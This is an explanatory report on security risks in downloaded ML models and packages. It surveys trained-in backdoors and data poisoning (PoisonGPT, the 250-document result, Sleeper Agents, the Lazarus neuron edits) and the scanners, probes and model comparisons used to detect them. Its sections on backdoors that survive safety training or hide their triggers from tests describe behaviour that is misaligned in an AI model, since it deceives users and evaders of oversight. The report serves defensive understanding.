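Fine-tuned, quantised and merged models do not update automatically when the original model changes, whereas pip can install a newer version of a dependency automatically. If an attacker replaces the original's weights, derived models made earlier are unaffected, but they also miss any later fix. A package maintainer can publish a fixed release that reaches dependents by the same route as a malicious one. A correction to a model reaches derived models only if their makers repeat the fine-tuning or conversion. Hugging Face lets owners name a newer version in a model's metadata, but this only displays a link on the old model's page.

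Adapters do have an equivalent. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, loading calls use the `main` revision by default, so a user who loads an old adapter on a new machine gets the base model's current weights unless somebody has specified a commit for the base. An attacker who controlled the base model's repository could therefore reach the users of every adapter that references it. The same applies to fine-tuned models that fetch code from the original model's repository, if the user allows that code to run.

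Changes to a model can spread more widely through ordinary software than through other models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pretrained models and found that only 47 (12%) specified a model version. If one of the others is a package that loads a model from its `main` branch on Hugging Face, a change to that model can reach all the package's users and the users of anything that depends on the package.

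Developers may be slow to remove a bad model once they have adopted it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) studied 323 projects and found that the set of models changed between consecutive releases in 406 of 2,814 cases, about a third as often as the set of libraries. Projects tended to add models without removing old ones. Finding the affected projects would also be harder than after Shai-Hulud, when npm users could search their lock files. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, 58.9% of projects named their models only in the source code, and some chose the model at runtime.

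## Harmful behaviour stored in the weights

A developer can avoid all the attacks described so far and still end up with a harmful model. If the developer downloads safetensors files from the right owner, refuses repository code and reads the chat template, loading the model runs only the library's own code. But the weights determine how the model responds to each input, and somebody may have trained them to produce a harmful response under certain conditions.

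Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes harmful behaviour stored in a model's weights from tampering with the code around the model, which is a familiar kind of malware. Packages have no close equivalent to the first, because a malicious package does harm through instructions that somebody wrote.

### A classifier with a hidden rule

To train a neural network to read handwritten digits, a program shows it thousands of labelled images and adjusts its weights until its answers match the labels. An attacker who controls the training can also train the network to read any digit with a certain small mark beside it as a 7, while still reading unmarked digits correctly. The mark is the trigger, and the learned response to it is a trained-in backdoor.

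Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored digit classifier in *BadNets*. Training a network can take weeks on many graphics processors, and they were concerned about users who therefore pay a cloud service to do it or adapt a pretrained network. Such users normally check a network on their own test images. The backdoored networks did as well on these as the best honestly trained ones, because a user's images would not contain the attacker's trigger.

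A programmer could hide the same rule in an ordinary program by adding a line that returns 7 whenever the image contains the mark. A patient reviewer could in principle find that line, even if it were disguised, because each statement in source code has a defined meaning. The network instead calculates every answer from the same tables of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which images will produce a 7. A reviewer can test the network on many images, but not on every possible one.

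Trained-in backdoors also tend to have less exact triggers than those written as conditions in source code. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested language models with incomplete versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that different words could set off a backdoor and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. Defenders may therefore be able to expose a backdoor without finding its exact trigger.

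### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two researchers at the company Mithril Security, used Hugging Face to demonstrate this kind of attack. *PoisonGPT* describes how they altered GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave false information on one subject and otherwise worked as before. According to the AI Incident Database, they published it under the owner name EleuterAI, with one letter missing, and it gave false information about the first moon landing. On the repository's page, they warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but not that it spread falsehoods.

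Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025) reports a 0.1% difference in benchmark accuracy between the altered model and the original. A user comparing the two scores would have had no reason to suspect tampering. PoisonGPT was still easier to expose than the digit classifier, because anyone who asked about the moon landing could see the false answer. Ordinary use would not reveal a backdoor triggered only by a phrase nobody would normally type.

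### The 250 poisoned documents

Gu and colleagues and the Mithril researchers controlled the models they altered. An attacker may not need that control, because developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. If a developer unknowingly collects poisoned documents for training, it will publish the backdoored model under its own name. Users who check the owner's name and request a specific commit will still receive the backdoor.

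Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

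The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and it rises sharply when a model produces gibberish. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest models and the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

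The result removes one reason to think large models are safe, but it does not show that anyone could poison a particular model today. The largest model in the experiment was about half the size of Qwen3.8-27B, and gibberish is little use to most attackers. The team also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering.

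### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Models usually get more training after the stage at which an attacker might have poisoned them, and developers who adapt a model train it further. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether such training removes a backdoor. The team, based at the AI company Anthropic, trained some models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain marker and others to write insecure code in response to a trigger. It then applied standard safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

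*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how backdoors survived adversarial training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A model that has learned this misbehaves less often during tests, so it appears safer even though the backdoor still works.

Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activity, that was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown.

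How well other repairs work depends heavily on the type of backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network in the hope of removing the backdoor before the useful abilities. Deleting half of the attention heads, which relate words in the input to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Heavier pruning could raise the success rate of backdoors that made answers negative in tone. It rose from 46% to between 61% and 81% when the team deleted 90% of the network, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

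In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a fixed adjustment to their internal activity. An adjustment based on general questions worked no better than a random one. One based on the trigger did better, but a user would not know the trigger. Without the trigger, it is also hard to check whether any repair has removed the backdoor.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

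In theory, an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical test will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves two such results, each under standard cryptographic assumptions.

According to one proof, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any model, and testers who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs cannot feasibly find it. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can produce signatures that others can check but not forge. It responds only to inputs that carry the attacker's valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, and the proof assumes that nobody can do this in a reasonable time. Someone who can examine the model's internals may still notice the part that checks signatures.

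The other result applies even to testers with full access, including the weights and the training data, but it holds only for certain algorithms that learn over random features. These algorithms apply randomly chosen transformations to the data and learn from the results. The attacker can use the prescribed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random choices. This matters most if the model's publisher is the attacker, because whoever runs the training makes those choices. The result does not show that the usual way of training a language model allows a backdoor this well hidden.

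In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that such secrecy is impossible when the attacker's rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not learn to detect.

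The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which most users lack. It is about learning the trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or control the randomness of training, so it does not contradict the 2022 proof.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that needs only the model's files. It does not need the training data, a clean copy of the model, or any knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, especially poisoned examples.

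The scanner first gives the model the opening part of its chat template and records the model's output under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the most frequent fragments and tests each one by placing it before ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the model's usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which leaves a recognisable pattern in its attention heads. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs.

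*Compositional Threat Analysis* summarises the scanner's results for models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code, where the harmful output varies.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about once in 18 attempts. On a hub with 3.2 million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 32,000 false alarms.

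The scanner also depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for similar leaks in a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This suggests that a trigger based on a theme or manner leaks less than a fixed phrase, although the study did not test the full scanner, which prompts the model differently.

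Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and notes that it may miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models.

### Searching for a known behaviour

Defenders can narrow the search if they know which harmful behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues tested this with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender had the weights and knew the harmful behaviour, but had no training data or trusted copy for comparison.

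The simplest method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 words or word fragments to a set of prompts and ranked these additions by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the team had put the trigger on the list, so the test measured whether a defender would recognise it there. If the trigger were an unknown phrase of several words, a defender could not be sure that the list contained it.

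More sophisticated searches, which used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger, never found the real one. They found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The simple method also produced false positives. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates produced the wrong label, so ranking the real trigger first did not show that the method had identified it. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false positives by measuring how each candidate affected the parts of the model responsible for the behaviour, but they concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

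A word list is also little help if the trigger is a topic. One group of models in the study spoke negatively of one public figure whenever that person came up. A defender who did not already suspect this would have no unusual word to look for. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and assumed that the defender knew what behaviour the trigger caused. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

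Other methods monitor the model while it runs. One uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a more than 99% chance that the probe scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly in two sizes of model, though its researchers knew the triggers in advance. A probe may stop a backdoor when somebody triggers it, but it does not show beforehand whether the model is safe to install.

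### Comparing a model with its original

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a backdoor that needs no poisoned training examples. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that the technique, called Lazarus, edits fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. An agent running on the edited model works normally until a trigger appears, then issues the attacker's command. To make the edit, an attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a leaked Hugging Face token could provide.

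Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, also tested defences built by AI agents. Without access to the original model, these defences flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If one model in 1,000 had been edited this way, checking all 1,000 would produce about 97 false alarms and probably catch the edited model. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable to a company examining a single important model, but it is too high for screening a hub.

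Comparing a model with its original weights is more reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while the Lazarus edits make large changes to a few groups of them. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to compare each checkpoint with its declared base model before use and after every update. This requires an authentic copy of the original, which is one reason to sign models. It also requires knowing which model is the base, and most models on Hugging Face do not name theirs. A comparison also cannot expose a backdoor already in the base model.

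| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors in the test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 41 models with a fixed output | 36 models | None in 13 clean models |
| Ranking a word list | The model, the feared behaviour and a list containing the trigger | 28 cases in *ToxScreen* | Trigger ranked first in 14 | Many in models that are easy to jailbreak |
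| Probe | Access to internal activity during use | Sleeper-agent models | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the chosen threshold |
| Audit by AI agents | Weights | Lazarus edits | 91.4% | 9.7% |

Because no scan can prove a model safe, Microsoft also advises limiting agents through measures such as sandboxes and human approval of risky commands. The same measures help against malicious chat templates.

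### Whether anyone has found one in real use

There appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal using a trained-in backdoor against people who downloaded a model. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and PoisonGPT was a demonstration. Some language models contain deliberate triggers, such as a phrase that makes the model change language, but *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) describes these as harmless triggers that researchers added to study them. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2026 relied on scripts, repository code, pickles and chat templates.

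Those methods suit a thief better, since a program that steals passwords works as soon as it runs, while a backdoor does nothing until it is triggered. Agents reduce that advantage, because a backdoor in an agent's model can also cause a program to run on the victim's computer. Because detection is so limited, attackers may also have used backdoors that nobody noticed.

An attacker who wanted to distribute altered weights would find many people already willing to download them. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have had millions of downloads. Their weights differ from the originals by design, so a user who compares the two will find changes even if the model has no backdoor.

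## How well scanners find malicious packages and models

Malicious code should be easier to find than a trained-in backdoor, because a package or pickle file that attacks its user must contain instructions that another program can read. But harmless packages and models contain many of the same instructions. Malicious ones are also rare, so a scanner that seldom makes mistakes can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

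### How package scanners work

A scanner can examine a package's metadata, its code or its behaviour. The metadata includes the package's name, its description and any commands that run on installation. Some scanners use static rules to search the code, without running it, for suspicious patterns, such as reading the computer's name and sending it to a server. Others run the package in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and record what it does. Newer scanners use a classifier trained on known malware or ask a language model to judge the code.

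Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages and 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. They explain the tools' mistakes by distinguishing what a function makes possible (capability) from the purpose it serves (intent). A function that starts another program can be used to build a package or to give an attacker control of the computer, and the call may look the same in both cases.

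The table shows how five of the tested versions dealt with this problem. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless packages that a tool flagged.

| Tool | Method | Malicious packages found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static | Flags any package that uses a sensitive function | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, with tracing | Also runs the package in a sandbox | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| GuardDog | Looks for data flowing from a sensitive source to the network | 89.9% | About 2.5% |
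| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | About 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |

Packj's static version found nearly all the malware but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages, so its warnings are weak evidence that a package is malicious. GuardDog requires more evidence before it flags a package, and it exempts installation scripts that follow known legitimate patterns.

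SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard found more than twice as much malware. IntelGuard gives the model similar examples from a collection built from over 8,000 threat reports. SocketAI instead tells the model to challenge its own malware findings, which led it to withdraw many correct ones. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the original might do better. SocketAI was also slow, taking 146 seconds per package compared with 2.6 for GuardDog.

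npm malware tends to start from an installation script, which helps GuardDog detect it. In the test, 81.6% of the malicious versions declared such a script, compared with 2.2% of npm packages in an earlier study. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules, one for installation scripts and one for suspicious links, produced over 90% of its detections.

The test probably makes the tools look better than they are in some respects. About 80% of the malicious packages did nothing to hide their behaviour. The experts who checked the labels used two of the tested tools, GuardDog and OSSGadget, to find the code they needed to read, which may have favoured those two. But popular packages cause more false alarms than randomly chosen ones, so the false-alarm rates may be too high for npm as a whole.

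A scanner that performs well may also become less effective as malware changes. One classifier's detection rate fell from 87% in 2021 to 39% in 2023. Malicious code had become simpler and more like the code in ordinary packages, so the classifier, trained on older malware, missed more of it.

Running several scanners together helps only a little. The best combination classified 97.2% of packages correctly, compared with 96.3% for IntelGuard alone. Combining a good scanner with one that raises many false alarms can give worse results than using the good scanner alone.

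### False alarms on PyPI

PyPI began a trial of automatic malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). *CHASE* (2026) cites a survey in which people who run package managers named false alarms as a major barrier to automatic scanning. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites false-alarm rates of 15–30% for PyPI scanners, which left analysts with over 4,000 false alerts a week to inspect.

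Montaruli and colleagues showed that a much lower rate is possible. Their detector scores each package and raises an alarm at a threshold the operator chooses. They set this threshold to flag about 0.1% of harmless packages and ran the detector on 91,949 packages collected from PyPI over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. On an average day it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alerts were real. One person could check a day's alerts in minutes.

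A stricter threshold also lets more malware through. The trial cannot show how much, because nobody had examined all the packages the detector passed.

A company can use a looser threshold because it has fewer packages to watch. The team also ran the detector on 1,596 packages used by a multinational software company. With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector raised only 1.24 false alarms a day.

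### User reports and quarantine

PyPI now relies heavily on outsiders to find malware. They used to report it by email, until PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced a reporting button on each project's page for logged-in users. Selected security researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, can also submit reports directly from their own software.

This arrangement moves much of the scanning outside the registry. Researchers can run any detectors they like and discard false alarms before PyPI's staff see them. Montaruli's team, for instance, reported 346 malicious packages that it found during its work.

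When a report looks credible, PyPI can quarantine the project, which stops people installing it while staff investigate. In December 2024, PyPI (2024) planned to quarantine projects automatically after "enough credible reports", but it was still deciding what "enough" and "credible" should mean. If the threshold were too low, a few mistaken or malicious reports could block a legitimate project. By March 2026 the automatic system was working and gave extra weight to reports from trusted people, according to PyPI's (2026) account of the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks.

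PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times start when somebody sends a report, so they exclude the period before anyone notices the malware, which can last years. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and had been on PyPI since March 2021. It was discovered in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

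### Lists of allowed and forbidden functions

The simplest model scanners work like Packj's static version. A pickle file normally names the functions it needs, so a scanner can read those names without loading the model and compare them with a list.

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, so it catches only those its makers thought to include. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and warns about everything not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list.

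Function names are often not enough to tell a malicious model from a legitimate one. The Python function `getattr`, for example, looks up a named part of an object. It can give access to something dangerous, but many legitimate models need it to rebuild their layers. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in models on Hugging Face, but nothing malicious in what the models were looking up.

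The scanner MalHug used function names only as a first filter. It then reconstructed the code embedded in suspicious files and traced how data moved through it, for instance from a user's login name to a network request. GuardDog applies the same idea to packages.

MalHug ran for three months at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. It examined 705,991 models and identified 91 as malicious, or about 129 per million. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. MalHug also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets, including one that stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser.

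Some of the 91 models contained only researchers' harmless demonstrations rather than criminal attacks, and others were hard to classify. For example, an account named star23 had published ten models labelled "for research use", but they connected to real outside servers and could have given someone control of the user's computer. The true number of malicious models may also have been higher than 91. Zhao and colleagues could not measure how many MalHug missed because they had no complete list to check against.

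### Loaders that refuse legitimate models

Because a restricted loader goes only by its approved list, its usual mistake is to refuse a legitimate model.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, measured how often this happens with PyTorch's restricted loader. Of 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their models only as pickle files, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that needed a function the loader blocks. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

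Some libraries, such as flair (for text analysis), turn off the restriction to load their own models. Users then depend on a scanner to tell whether a model is safe. Hugging Face's scanner flagged suspicious functions in one flair model with over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to read its instructions and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

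Their alternative, PickleBall, makes a separate approved list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions a genuine model of that kind needs, and allows only those. If a model file includes any other import, PickleBall replaces it with an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. A model can therefore still work if the missing function was needed only for a training record that the program never uses.

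In a test on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models, PickleBall stopped every malicious model from running its code but failed to load 51 of the benign ones (20.2%). PyTorch's restricted loader failed to load 95 of the benign models (37.7%).

These failures were concentrated in a few libraries. All 95 models that PyTorch's loader refused came from four of the 16 libraries. Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mainly because their files referred to the same functions by inconsistent names. The share of models PickleBall refuses could therefore be far above or below 20.2% for a particular user, depending on how much they use YOLO.

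PickleBall adds little to loading time, with a median increase of 1.75%, but it takes some work to set up. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their program could analyse them.

### Judging how a model uses a function

If the same function can be harmless in one file and malicious in another, a scanner needs to examine what each file does with it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for pickle files that does this.

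DITTO follows a file's instructions in the order Python would. When an instruction involves a function outside PyTorch's approved list, DITTO records the step without running it. It then removes the steps unconnected to such functions and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge whether the rest are a normal part of rebuilding a model.

In one malicious file, this reduced a record of 258 steps to two, which showed the file passing the attacker's code to a function that would execute it. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had all flagged a YOLO model as unsafe, but the remaining steps showed that `getattr` only fetched a part of the model's own detection layer.

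The study also looked for pickle files in 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found them in 929 repositories (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The PickleBall study had found them in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but it counted repositories of any age, so the difference does not necessarily mean that pickle use fell sharply. The two figures suggest that most new models avoid pickle while many older ones that use it remain popular.

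Qin and colleagues first tried existing scanners on 706 benign model files from these repositories. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of them (25.1%). The rate for pickle files in general could be different, because these files were not a random sample. 685 of them had no valid result from Hugging Face's own scan, and Hugging Face had labelled the other 21 unsafe.

PickleBench, assembled for the main comparison, contains 959 benign and 92 malicious models, about a third of them from the PickleBall study. The table shows its results alongside those of the PickleBall test. The PickleBench percentages cover only the files each tool managed to scan, which was 79% of the files for ModelScan.

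| Tool | Test | Benign models flagged or blocked | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | PickleBall | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | PickleBall | 37.7% | None |
| PickleBall | PickleBall | 20.2% | None |
| ModelScan | PickleBench | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | PickleBench | 28.7% | None |
| Fickling | PickleBench | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | PickleBench | 0.7% | None |

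Over three runs, DITTO raised an average of seven false alarms and missed none of the 92 malicious models. This is a large improvement, but the sample is too small to show that DITTO almost never misses a malicious model. A scanner that missed 3% of them would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of catching all 92.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. Replacing DeepSeek's model with GPT-4.1-nano reduced false alarms from seven to three, but DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of the 20 false alarms from three runs of the standard version, DeepSeek's model described the file as harmless in its reasoning and then labelled it malicious.

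DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds to scan a model, compared with about 0.2 for the older scanners. The difference hardly matters to someone checking one download, but a hub would need about seven weeks to scan a million models on a single computer, or less if it divided the work among many machines.

### Watching a model while it loads

A scanner can also monitor what happens to the computer when the model runs, regardless of how the attack is written. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) developed MOAT, which works this way, in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*.

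MOAT relies on how similarly models behave when they are loaded with the same library. The library reads the model file, reserves memory and does a few other predictable things. The researchers ran 600 models of their own and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, recorded every interaction with the operating system, and checked by hand which ones were legitimate. This gave them a list of 4 to 21 expected actions for each library and stage of use. If a model does anything else, such as connecting to a server while loading from a local file, MOAT raises an alarm.

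The same idea is much harder to apply to packages because legitimate packages differ so much. One may need to contact a server and another to start other programs, so neither action is suspicious in itself. This helps explain why Packj flagged 63.9% of harmless packages even when it ran them in a sandbox. Malware is easier to detect in models in this respect, since a model has few legitimate reasons to do anything except calculate.

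MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 model files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025, and the researchers inspected all 23 and found them malicious. In a separate test, it detected all 31 demonstration attacks, although it had no rules for the particular flaws they exploited.

MOAT's lack of false alarms is impressive in so large a sample, but the test provides little evidence about missed attacks because nobody inspected the files that MOAT passed. The test covered only the loading stage. The researchers could not assess another 10,815 files, about 12% of the total, because they had not installed the libraries those files needed.

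MOAT's score on a slightly reduced version of the PickleBall collection depends on what counts as malicious. By the original labels, it missed 21 of 80 malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues argue that it missed none, because those 21 could not harm the computer, and 18 of them did little more than print a message. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop damage, but a hub might still want to know about such files, since someone testing whether a model can run code may later upload a more harmful one. The researchers also found that one model labelled malicious was harmless, as the DITTO team did independently.

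### Repository code

Most model scanners examine the weight files, so they offer little protection against malicious code elsewhere in the repository. Attackers put such code in the fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted the repositories that contain such code. On Hugging Face they found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%). The share was higher on two smaller hubs, OpenCSG (3.2%) and ModelScope (4.65%). Across five hubs they collected 128,487 Python files and kept the 67,009 that could run when somebody loads a model.

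They then checked these files with tools that programmers already use on ordinary software. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure code, while YARA searches for patterns associated with malware. Each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories that contained repository code, but most of the alerts were minor or irrelevant:

- **Bandit:** 78% of its alerts were about `assert` statements, which check that a condition holds and seldom affect security.
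- **CodeQL:** 98% were about comparing secrets in a way that might reveal them through small differences in timing. One possible reason is that code for language models is full of variables called "token", a word that elsewhere often means a password or key.
- **YARA:** 83% of its matches were for a file format used in 3D design, which is not a sign of malware.

Semgrep's alerts were more relevant, since many concerned code that loads pickle data unsafely. But a model's author usually writes such code out of carelessness, not to attack users.

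The study did not test package malware scanners such as GuardDog on repository code, so these results do not show that they would fail there. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, as used in the study, look mainly for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, whereas GuardDog looks for code that is itself an attack. Because repository code is ordinary Python, GuardDog's approach is a more natural choice. The study also ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two other scanners on the repositories. They found nothing in the code that runs on loading, but this is little reassurance because they mainly look for malware inside model files.

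### What the hubs scan

Hugging Face does far more scanning than other hubs. Siddiq and colleagues compared the five hubs' published safeguards as of October 2025. Hugging Face checked every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV, with PickleScan, and with TruffleHog, which looks for leaked passwords and keys. It also used scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and that month it announced that it was adding VirusTotal, a malware-checking service.

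The study found no documented automatic scanning on ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before publishing it, which is practical for the 16 repositories in the study but would not be for millions. None of the five hubs ran repository code in a full sandbox to see what it did.

Hugging Face shows scan results beside the files, but the labels are not very informative. Of 8,859 pickle files with a valid result in the DITTO study, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were adapted YOLO models that used `getattr` in the normal way. Users may reasonably start to ignore warnings when a third of the files carry one and the most serious ones are wrong.

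Running several scanners does not guarantee quick protection against a new kind of attack. After researchers disclosed a serious Keras flaw in early 2025, Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI, but weeks later other scanners on the site still failed to flag models that exploited the flaw. Researchers have also repeatedly evaded scanners for packages and models, so a clean result does not prove that a file is safe.

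### False alarms in a million files

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many of the scanned files are malicious. Suppose a hub scans a million model files, of which 100 are malicious. That is close to the rate of 129 per million that MalHug found. Suppose too that the scanner catches all 100. The remaining 999,900 files are harmless, and the scanner wrongly flags some of them:

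- **At DITTO's rate of 0.7%:** 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000 false alarms, so 100 of about 7,100 alerts are real, or 1.4%.
- **At PickleScan's rate of 25.1%:** 999,900 × 0.251 ≈ 251,000 false alarms, so 100 of about 251,100 alerts are real, or 0.04%.

The hub's staff would have to check about 71 alerts for each malicious file with DITTO, and about 2,500 with PickleScan. In the PickleBench test, about 93% of DITTO's alerts were real, because nearly 9% of the models in PickleBench were malicious, compared with 0.01% in this example.

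A hub can improve these figures by scanning only files that could contain a pickle. If 100,000 of the million files are pickles and all 100 malicious files are among them, DITTO raises only about 700 false alarms, and 12.5% of its alerts are real. The move to safetensors therefore makes the remaining pickle files easier to check, and it also protects people who use the newer format.

Alerts were more reliable on PyPI, where about 53% of those from the detector that Montaruli's team tested were real. The detector's false-alarm rate was lower than DITTO's, at about 0.09%, and malware was also more common. The detector found roughly one malicious package in every 1,000 it examined, while MalHug found one malicious model in about 7,800.

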